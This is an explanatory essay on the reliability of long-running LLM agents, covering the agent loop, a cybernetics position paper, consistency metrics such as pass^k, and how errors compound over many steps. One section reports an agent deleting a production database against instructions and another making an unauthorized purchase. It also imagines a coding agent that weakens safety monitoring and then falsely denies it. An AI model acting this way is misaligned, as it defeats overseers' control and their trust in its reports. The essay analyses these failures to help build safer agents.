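# Reliability, lifelong running and self-improvement in long-running LLM agents

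## The agent loop and the three requirements

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop. The model takes in text and produces more text, which can include a request to run a command, open a file or load a web page. Ordinary code carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model responds again. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

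People use such agents to fix software, operate desktop programs and search the scientific literature. Runs range from four steps to thousands. Long runs are harder to trust because an early mistake can affect every later step and the agent can lose track of its original instructions.

### One task, step by step

*Agent loop*, the manual for Anthropic's agent-building toolkit, gives an example in which a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests are short programs that check whether other code, here the file auth.ts, does what it should. The model starts with a *context*, which is all the text it can read at that moment: the request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. It responds with an *action*, a request to run the tests. The surrounding code runs them and gets an *observation*, in this case three failures. It adds the action and observation to the end of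 the context, and the model reads the whole context again.

In its second response, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. In its third, it edits auth.ts and re-runs the tests, and this time all three pass. Its fourth response reports the fix in one sentence and requests no tool, so the loop ends. Each step appends the action a and the observation o to the context c, giving c + a + o.

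("Step" is the clearest word for one pass through the loop. Anthropic's engineers call it a turn, while their counterparts at OpenAI use "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer.)

The model carries nothing from one step to the next except this growing text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the full conversation to the model with every request, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A wrong guess at step 2 therefore stays in the input at every later step until something removes it. The loop stops when the model responds without calling a tool, and nothing in the loop checks that the closing sentence is true. A programmer can cap the number of steps, but a cap of two in this example would have stopped the agent before it edited anything.

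The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, defines the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. The harness can also refuse a tool call and return the refusal to the model as the observation. A correctly written rule in the harness holds every time, whereas the model might not follow a rule in its prompt.

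Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its own output. Bolin points out that an agent making hundreds of tool calls can use up the whole window. A single long log or file can take thousands of tokens. Harnesses usually handle this with *compaction*, which replaces older text with a shorter summary when the context nears the limit. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Detailed instructions from early in the conversation can disappear during compaction, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a separate file that the harness sends again with every request.

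### The position paper and its three requirements

*Agent Cybernetics Is the Missing Science of Foundation Agents* (Wang, Yang, Zhao, Lin and Hu, May 2026) argues that engineers have built foundation agents, its term for the kind of agent described above, by trial and error. It accepts that tool loops, memory stores and harnesses are useful, but argues that nobody can yet say from first principles when a long-running agent will stay on its task, or what its design needs before it can safely change itself. The paper proposes taking those principles from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. It is a position paper that offers definitions, arguments and engineering advice but no experiments of its own, so support for its advice has to come from elsewhere.

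They set out three requirements. *Reliability* means that an agent does what people intend without unauthorized access, cascading failures or irreversible harm, and that it fails gracefully and safely when it cannot do a task well. This requirement ranks safety above performance. *Lifelong running* means operating for very long periods, possibly indefinitely, while using accumulated experience. An agent that runs for a month but uses no experience from the first three weeks meets only the first part of this requirement. *Self-improvement* means getting better at unfamiliar tasks through structured trial and error, without needing a human to step in.

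According to the paper, the three requirements form a strict hierarchy, in which lifelong running depends on reliability and self-improvement depends on both. In the login file example, suppose the agent follows its fix by saving a note for future sessions on where such bugs usually come from. If the fix was wrong and the tests missed it, the note is wrong too, and every later session starts from that error. An agent with no usable record of its earlier tasks also cannot tell whether the note helped. The paper concludes that engineers should build and evaluate the three in order, starting with reliability.

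"Strict" is too strong, though. The same paper says that lifelong running ultimately requires updates to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to absorb what the agent has experienced. Such updates are lasting changes to the agent meant to improve its performance, so lifelong running itself requires self-improvement. Agents can also become more reliable by learning from their failures, so reliability can depend on self-improvement too. A weaker claim still holds: an agent's changes to itself are only as trustworthy as the checks and records it uses to judge them.

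### Cybernetics and the closed loop

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field of cybernetics after the Greek word for steersman. He and his colleagues had noticed that steam-engine governors, ships' steering engines and a hand reaching for a pencil all follow the same loop of acting, sensing the error and correcting it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the homeostat, a machine that restored its own balance after a disturbance, and published an early cybernetics textbook in 1956. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), brought cybernetics to engineering. He wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) under house arrest during the American hunt for communists, according to *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, a profile by Caltech's aeronautics laboratories (GALCIT). Gao (2014), in *Engineering Cybernetics*, credits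 Qian with questioning a basic assumption of control theory, that engineers know the properties of the system they want to control. Language models pose a similar problem because their behavior is hard to predict.

Wang and colleagues take from Qian the aim of building reliable systems out of unreliable parts. In their version, the language model is the unreliable part, and the harness and its monitors provide the reliability. John von Neumann (1952) had lectured on the same aim at Caltech two years before Qian's book, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. GALCIT lists von Neumann's theory of error control among the subjects of Qian's book.

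Feedback is the oldest idea in the field, and heating a house shows how it works. A heater on a timer is an *open loop* because it gives out the same heat whatever the indoor temperature. Suppose this heat keeps the rooms 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. The house is a comfortable 20 degrees when it is 5 outside, but if the outside temperature drops to −5, the house cools to 10 and stays there, because the timer gets no information about the indoor temperature.

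A thermostat closes the loop. It measures the room temperature T, compares it with a setting of 20, and calls for more heat the larger the shortfall. (Most household thermostats just switch the heating on and off, but a proportional one makes the arithmetic simpler.) If each degree of shortfall brings enough heat to warm the house by 9 degrees, the temperature settles where

T = T_outside + 9 × (20 − T).

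That gives 18.5 degrees in the mild weather and 17.5 in the cold. The same ten-degree cold snap lowers the indoor temperature by ten degrees with the timer and by one degree with the thermostat. In general, feedback of strength k shrinks a disturbance of this kind by a factor of 1 + k, without a weather forecast or any information about why the house got cold.

Feedback can fail in two ways. If the thermometer is stuck, the thermostat will bring the house to the wrong temperature and hold it there. A correction that is too strong or too late will overshoot, and Wiener warned that a badly designed thermostat can send a house into violent swings of temperature. He also gave the example of a railway signalman, who must not assume that a switch has moved just because he pulled the lever. The switch may have frozen, so a telltale in the signal tower shows him its actual position.

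Wang and colleagues' first principle starts from the fact that an agent loop is not closed just because every observation goes into the context. In a failure they call *feedback blindness*, the output of a failed test is in the context, but the model continues with its old plan, so its next action doesn't depend on the failure. On a command line, the agent gets an error code and issues the next command as if the last one had worked. In a literature search, it summarizes paper after paper without ever changing its hypotheses.

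The proposed remedy is to build the feedback into the harness. After every edit, the harness runs the tests, shows the model any failures, tells it to find the root cause, and rejects a further edit that comes without a written diagnosis. The harness can enforce the test runs and the rejections, but it cannot ensure that the diagnosis guides the edit, because a model can write one and then make the edit it would have made anyway. The paper reports no trial measuring how often that would happen.

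The quality of the feedback also varies widely between tasks. Tests give coding agents an immediate pass or fail. An agent that works through screenshots gets plenty of information immediately but has to interpret it. In research, feedback is sparse and late, so the paper sensibly concludes that agents there should act more cautiously. The paper gives less attention to another difference from the thermostat, which compares two numbers by a fixed mechanism. In many agent tasks, the language model judges how far off the result is, even though the loop is supposed to catch that model's errors. The login example avoids this problem because a test program, not the model, counts the failures.

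### The six principles

Closed-loop feedback is one of six principles in the paper, each of which the authors derive from a law of classical cybernetics.

| Principle | In plain words | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed-loop feedback | Make each action depend on the observed result of the last one. | Reliability |
| 2. Requisite variety | Give the agent a range of responses to match the range of problems it will meet. | Reliability |
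| 3. Goal homeostasis | Keep pulling the agent back to its goal, and revise the goal only when that keeps failing. | Lifelong running |
| 4. Black-box modelling | Learn how the environment behaves by probing it, and treat manuals as possibly wrong. | Lifelong running |
| 5. Second-order regulation | Watch the agent's own behaviour for loops and low confidence, and change method or call a human. | Reliability |
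| 6. Context entropy minimization | Keep in the context only what helps with decisions still to come. | Lifelong running |

No principle supports only self-improvement. The authors count four (1, 3, 5 and 6) as main supports for both self-improvement and at least one other requirement, which fits their view that self-improvement depends on the other two requirements.

They recommend that builders who cannot do everything at once start with closed-loop feedback and then add second-order regulation, which they consider the easiest gain available. A few statistics over the agent's recent actions would show that it keeps repeating the same failing edit, and collecting them would require no change to the model. Their claim that coding, computer-use and research agents all lack such monitors is too sweeping. According to Anthropic, if one enormous file keeps refilling the context after each summary,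 Claude Code stops automatic compaction after a few attempts and shows an error instead of looping. This is a loop detector in a shipping product, though it monitors only compaction and not the agent's choice of actions.

### Objections and replies

Wang and colleagues answer three objections to their programme. The objection with the most history behind it is that a theory of architecture is unnecessary because more data, larger models and more computing power have solved most problems in deep learning. They reply that scaling improves the model's ability to choose a good action from a given context, whereas cybernetics concerns the structure in which the model operates, such as what feedback it gets and what happens to its goal over time. The distinction is fair, but scaling might also reduce the structural problems, since a better model might heed a failed test without a harness forcing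 it to. Anthropic reports that smarter models already need less prescriptive engineering, which favours the objection, but it predicts in the same guide that managing a finite context will remain central however good models get.

Other critics find the theory too abstract to help anyone build anything. The paper responds by pointing to recommendations that it calls specific and falsifiable, and some of them are. For example, it recommends restating the goal and the list of unfinished items every 20 to 50 steps, and adding a solution to the agent's skill library only after it has worked on at least two further cases. Researchers could test either of these as written. But many of the other recommendations can't be falsified until someone chooses a value for a threshold that the paper leaves as a Greek letter, such as how dissimilar a search query must be from the original question before it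 counts as drift.

Another objection is that none of this is new. The authors largely accept this about the components. They agree, for instance, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, resembles a feedback control system. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey from three months earlier, had already described RLHF this way, with the model as the system, human feedback as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. An earlier paper, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), also called for a theory of whole agents. It urged researchers to study the abilities that emerge from an agentic system instead of looking at the model alone, and proposed drawing on psychology, neuroscience and biology. The diagnosis does not depend on cybernetics either. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*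 (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that long tasks are brittle because errors accumulate and that memory relies too heavily on temporary context windows, but it built its account around persistent workspaces and reusable skills.

Wang and colleagues respond that the old laws explain why existing practices work, and that arranging the pieces systematically exposes gaps. They name two different gaps as the biggest. In their comparison of coding, computer use and research, the element most consistently missing from current systems is monitoring of an agent's own behaviour. In their appendix, it is a mechanism for revising the goal. Either finding would be useful. The paper does not establish the stronger claim that the theory can predict which fixes will carry over from one kind of task to another, because it offers no prediction that was made in advance and then checked.

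## What reliability means for an agent

Wang and colleagues put reliability at the base of their hierarchy but propose no way to measure it. Researchers who do measure it first separate it from capability. An agent is *capable* of a task if it can succeed at it once, and *reliable* if it keeps succeeding and stops without doing damage when it can't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times. The agent can evidently process a refund, but two passengers with identical claims may get opposite answers.

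### Counting successes

The usual score for an agent is *pass@1*, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over a benchmark's tasks. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate ten fixes and keep one that works. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which is the measure the airline needs.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k along with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. To estimate pass^k on a task, they run it n times, count the c successes, and work out the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all succeeded:

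pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 runs out of 8 has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, on that task. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 61% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured 25% is more than ten times higher.

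The reason is that some tasks are much easier for the agent than others. Suppose it always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and has a 48% chance per attempt on the rest. Its average is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 61%, and its pass^8 is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.48^8 = 25%. Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, but a single success rate for all tasks would not. Yao and colleagues found that success rates varied widely from task to task for a related model, GPT-4 Turbo. Some tasks must still succeed on some attempts and fail on others, because if the agent always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would also be 61%.

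Clustered failures are easier to manage than random ones because an operator can find the tasks that always fail and send them to a person. Some of the clustering may come from the benchmark, because an agent will fail a task with a wrong answer key every time. According to Rabanser and colleagues, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, and later versions corrected the shop tasks too.

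Newer models show the same pattern at a higher level. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *E-Bench*, gave 11 models 323 tasks in simulated versions of a mobile game, a music service and a meeting scheduler. Each model had three attempts at each task, every time with a fresh copy of the database. These are the four models with the highest averages:

| Model | Solved at least once in three | Average attempt | Solved all three times | Solved only sometimes |
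|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 87.6% | 73.8% | 58.8% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 72.0% | 57.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 68.8% | 50.8% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.5% | 66.1% | 52.3% | 28.2% |

If Kimi-K3 had a 73.8% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would solve 98% of the tasks at least once and 40% all three times. The real figures are much closer together, so its failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. Still, on more than a quarter of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Grok 4.5 has a lower average than Opus 4.8 but solved more tasks all three times. The difference is only about five tasks, which is too few to rank the two models, but it shows that the two scores can put models in a different order.

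*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by pass@1 to isolate consistency. Kimi-K3 scores 0.80 on this ratio and Opus 4.8 scores 0.74. But the ratio still depends on capability. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 90% success rate would score 0.81 over three attempts and an agent with a 50% rate would score 0.25, even with no difference in how their failures were spread across tasks.

All these scores treat an attempt as either a success or a failure. Zheng and colleagues count a run as a success only if the final database matches the right answer exactly, and a single task can require up to 221 changes. An agent that makes 220 of 221 changes gets the same score as an agent that does nothing. *Partial credit* fixes this by dividing the task into weighted parts and adding up the weights of the parts the agent completes.

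### Longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used partial credit to study how performance changes with task length. They ran 10 open models (ones whose weights anyone can download) on 396 tasks. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The tasks cover software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks at each of four lengths in each subject. The lengths are based on estimated human working time and range from under five minutes to over two hours.

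One of their software tasks is to repair a web application that makes a separate database query for every order. The agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that did everything except keep the data intact would score 0.80. Partial credit therefore measures progress, but an agent can score high while causing harm that a reliable agent has to avoid.

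With the standard harness, the average partial-credit scores of the ten models were:

| Domain | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Reliability falls by half on software work but barely changes on document work. The most likely explanation is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of an agent's workload. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Counting an agent's steps as well as the hours a person would need should therefore help predict how well it will do on a long job.

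Khanal and colleagues define their "reliability decay curve" as pass^k at each task length, but they plot pass@1, which falls on average from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones. They also use pass@1 on the very long tasks to rank models by reliability. The results therefore reveal less about repeated success than the paper's title suggests. For example, GLM-4.5 Air's drop from first place on short tasks to fourth on very long ones reflects its relative capability at each length. That comparison is still useful for choosing a model for long jobs.

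Another measure in the paper divides the variance in success rates among long tasks by the variance among short ones. The ratio is about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four best models and below 1.3 for the other six. The paper calls a high ratio a signature of capability and advises choosing models that have one. But the ratio adds very little to the two success rates behind it, because a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. GLM-4.5 Air succeeds on 90.7% of the shorter tasks and 72.7% of the longer ones, so the formula gives a ratio of 2.35, close to the reported 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26.

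The detector for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress, has a bigger problem. It looks at the last five tool calls and calculates their entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the calls that went to tool i. It reports a meltdown when H exceeds 1.711 bits and has risen since the previous window. Five calls spread over three tools give at most 1.52 bits, so the alarm can sound only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, searches the web, edits the file and runs the tests reaches the maximum of 2.32 bits, though it may be working perfectly well. An agent stuck on one tool scores zero.

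The harness has a separate check that ends a run when the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. An agent that repeats a call with slightly different arguments gets past both checks. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's most surprising claim, that the best models melt down most often, with rates of 19% for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for MiniMax M2.5 on very long tasks. The paper attributes this partly to strong models calling one tool repeatedly with small variations, but that would lower the entropy. The higher rates may instead reflect better models using more kinds of tools. A comparison with runs labelled by people could settle this, but the table meant to report the detector's precision and recall is blank.

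Their second harness gave the agent a notepad and added its contents to the prompt at every step. No model scored higher with it on the longer tasks. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and Mistral 24B from 0.71 to 0.58. The authors conclude that memory "universally" hurts, although by their own count it hurt six models and left four about the same. That count is also inconsistent, because they label a drop of 0.03 neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for two other models. The harness capped both steps and input, and the agent used up steps taking notes and input rereading them. The result is a good reason not to add a simple notepad by default, but it is weak evidence about better memory designs.

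### Four dimensions

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job for a set length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents. People disagree about whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Nobody can list all the web pages and requests an agent will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. A benchmark fixes the definition of failure, the inputs and the software, so the probability is easy to calculate, but it may not hold in real use.

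The classical definition also includes time, which an end-of-run score leaves out. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) accounts for time by recording the step at which each agent first gave up on a 20-step waiting task.

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and each ran every task five times.

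| Dimension | What it asks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Low for all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when a tool fails or a user rewords the request? | Most models cope with tool failures, but rewording still trips many of them |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? | Average confidence is more accurate, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
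| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Averaged over the first three dimensions, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents fail less often than they did in 2024 because accuracy rose a lot over the same period, but the reliability measures are meant to exclude accuracy. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. The airline agent with three approvals out of five scores 0.04. An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1.

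That last feature matters for another of their results, that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The authors suggest that large models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But a weak model that fails most tasks every time will also get a high consistency score.

Reliability may improve as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The *E-Bench* results suggest that consistency can improve with capability even before accuracy is perfect. When Zheng and colleagues let the agents write code to call their tools, Opus 4.8's average rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and the share of tasks it solved all three times rose even more, from 50.8% to 68.7%. The case for measuring reliability separately is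 stronger for its other dimensions, since a higher success rate doesn't show whether the agent can recognize its own failures or how much damage they do.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But their safety score can also hide rare, severe violations. They multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from 1, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a major one as 1. An agent that commits one major violation in 100 runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four minor ones. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should check the number of severe violations before the score.

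Wang and colleagues' definition instead puts safety first and doesn't explicitly require consistency. It does require an agent to fail gracefully, which depends on predictability, because an agent can stop in time only if it or its harness gets a warning before it fails.

### How many responses an agent needs

To fail gracefully, an agent also needs a suitable response when things go wrong. Wang and colleagues' second principle concerns how many different responses it needs. The principle comes from Ashby's law of requisite variety, which they sum up as "only variety can absorb variety". A system's variety V is the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. If the environment has variety V(E) and the regulator meant to control it has variety V(R), the variety left in the outcome is at least V(E) − V(R). Complete control therefore requires V(R) to be at least V(E).

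Suppose a web server can have 16 different faults, the agent looking after it has 4 possible responses, and any one response turns different faults into different results. At most one of those results can be the state the owner wants, so each response can fix only one fault. The agent can therefore fix at most 4 of the 16 faults, and would need 16 responses to fix them all. Because the 16 faults share 4 responses, at least one response must handle four or more faults, which leave the server in at least four different states. In base-2 logarithms, 4 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leaves at least 2 bits of outcome.

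That argument holds only if the same response to two different faults never produces the same outcome. Wang and colleagues state the law without this condition, and many of the most useful responses violate it. Suppose 12 of the 16 faults damage the server's files in different ways, such as a bad edit, a deleted table or a half-finished update. Restoring last night's backup returns the server to the same healthy state after any of them. If the other four faults each need their own remedy, the agent needs five responses instead of 16. If the backup fixed all 16 faults, one response would be enough, even though the agent would still need 4 bits of variety according to the formula. Restarting a crashed program works in much the same way, and so does stopping and calling a human.

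The law is also hard to apply to a language model by counting responses. There are more than 10^39 possible commands of 20 characters, so an agent that can type any command has far more responses than any list of faults would require, but it can still choose the wrong one. The law is more useful when the tools limit what the agent can do. In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent that can only edit text can't install a missing software package, however capable the model is. The practical advice for designers is to give an agent a few general ways to recover, and then look for the faults that none of them covers.

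Many of those faults involve actions nobody can undo. A backup will restore a deleted customer list, minus the day's changes, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent to everyone on the list.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Wang and colleagues propose that the harness sort every command before running it:

| Type of action | Example | When the agent may take it |
|---|---|---|
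| Read-only | List the files in a folder | At any time |
| Recoverable | Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | When the model's confidence is above a threshold |
| Destructive | Erase a disk or delete a database table | When its confidence is above a much higher threshold and a human approves |

For a destructive command, they also want the harness to demand a dry run, which shows what the command would do without doing it. High confidence never replaces human approval. This is wise given the results on predictability, because a model that can't tell its successes from its failures will sometimes be confident about a disastrous action. Such a mistake may destroy data, not just waste time as it would if the action could be undone.

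The rule fits well with a case that Rabanser and colleagues list, in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database even though its instructions forbade it. A harness that detected the command and held it for approval would have left the decision to a person.

Sorting actions into these categories is hard because whether an action is recoverable depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. Deleting a file is recoverable while a backup exists, but not if the agent has already deleted the backup, so a fixed list of dangerous commands isn't enough. "Destructive" is also a misleading name for the last category. Sending an email destroys nothing, but Wang and colleagues elsewhere count it among the actions that an agent can't take back, and the rule makes sense only if such actions need approval too. The rule also lets an agent read anything without a check, although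 reading can do lasting harm. Once an agent has opened a private medical record, closing the file doesn't restore the patient's privacy.

Approval takes time because a person has to look at each request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight could become a bottleneck, and they do not settle which actions should require it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because people review their work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant with that review but unacceptable when it runs without it.

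### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent can also fail by getting past a restriction and continuing its task. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator made an unauthorized purchase, bypassing the step where the user should have confirmed it.

Suppose a company's safety monitoring slows down its coding agent. Someone tells the agent to speed up the build, and it takes this routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring. When asked later, it falsely denies having done so.

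Pass^k would not detect this behaviour and could reward it. A benchmark that checks only the final result counts it as a success when an agent gets around a restriction to finish the job, and as a failure when the agent stops and reports the obstacle. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass τ-bench while breaking the shop's policy. A company that chose or trained its agents only for repeated success might get more of these workarounds.

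Wang and colleagues' definition rightly counts unauthorized access as a failure of reliability even when it causes little harm, so a reliable agent would have stopped. But the definition applies only if someone has settled what the agent is authorized to do. The imagined coding agent treats an ordinary instruction as permission, so a general rule against unauthorized actions would help only if the agent, or preferably the harness, could detect that the instruction gave no such permission.

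The measures of Rabanser and colleagues would record a violation if the evaluator had listed the restriction in advance, but the safety score would hardly change. One minor violation in every 100 runs gives a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9975. The compliance score, the share of runs without any violation, is the better measure here.

The reversibility rule does worse. It would class weakening the monitoring as recoverable, because someone can restore it later, and let a confident agent go ahead. But nobody can go back and watch what the agent did while the monitoring was weaker. The rule would require approval for Operator's purchase only if the harness recognized that a click on a web page would spend the user's money. Both cases call for a check on permission, separate from the one on reversibility. A harness could refuse any change to its own monitoring, even one that is easy to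 reverse.

Rabanser and colleagues got their confidence scores by asking each agent, after it had finished, how sure it was that it had succeeded. Asking the agent is a reasonable way to study honest mistakes, but it can't establish whether the agent broke a rule, because the agent might falsely deny it. To check for rule-breaking, an evaluator needs a log of the agent's actions, kept by the harness where the agent can't change it.

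## How errors accumulate over thousands of steps

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and a single bad step ruins the task. The chance of getting through two steps is p × p, and the chance of getting through t steps is

p^t.

An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

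The same formula gives the longest task an agent can finish with a chosen probability s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length. It grows very quickly as p approaches 1:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
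|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 90% |

To finish 1,000 steps 90% of the time, an agent needs a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/1000), or about 0.999895, which is one error in roughly 9,500 steps.

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving p from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a single-step test by less than one percentage point, but it would make the feasible task ten times longer. Progress that looks slow on short tests can therefore be fast on long tasks, which is the illusion in the paper's title. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to make a much gloomier argument, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the outlook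 depends on whether p keeps rising.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened earlier in the run, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real agents violate both assumptions. The agent in the login example fixed the three failing tests it started with, and an agent that can also repair its own mistakes will last longer than p^t predicts. An agent whose mistakes cause further mistakes will fail sooner.

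### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that accuracy stays constant, using a task so simple that failures had to come from its length. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each step it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 17, "chair" is −42 and "river" is 8, the correct totals are 17, −25 and −17. The words arrive one at a time and the dictionary stays in context, so the model needs no plan or outside knowledge.

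In one experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy fell during the run. Sinha and colleagues count an update as right if the model adds correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if a model writes −24 instead of −25 and then adds 8 to get −16, the last step counts as right. The decline therefore means the models got worse at adding the next number, and weren't just carrying a wrong total forward.

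The model's accuracy might have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy at step 100. Correcting every answer isolated the effect of length, while adding more errors to a history of the same length showed the effect of the mistakes.

Both effects were real. With a clean history, open models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at step 100, so size had largely solved the length problem on this task. (A later section covers other problems with longer and messier contexts.) But the accuracy of these large models still fell as the share of planted errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. They think the likely cause is that language models learn to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a history full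 of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why size didn't prevent self-conditioning.

Thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at step 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier steps, so the model approached each step afresh. Deleting old history reduced self-conditioning in non-thinking models too. Telling them to check their answers didn't fully remove it.

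Thinking has not necessarily solved the problem for agents in general. The thinking models' reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. They could ignore those answers, presumably because all the words were still in the context and they could redo the whole sum. An agent that has edited forty files can't ignore its earlier edits, because the edits are now part of the project. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA and a web-shopping test.

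They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though the labs have since replaced all these models. The largest models that answered without reasoning managed no more than six. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to one error in about 9,750 additions, which is just enough for 90% success over 1,000 steps. So a model could already meet that requirement in 2025 if the steps were easy enough.

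### The half-life model

Steps in real work are unequal and hard to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating their success rate to human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

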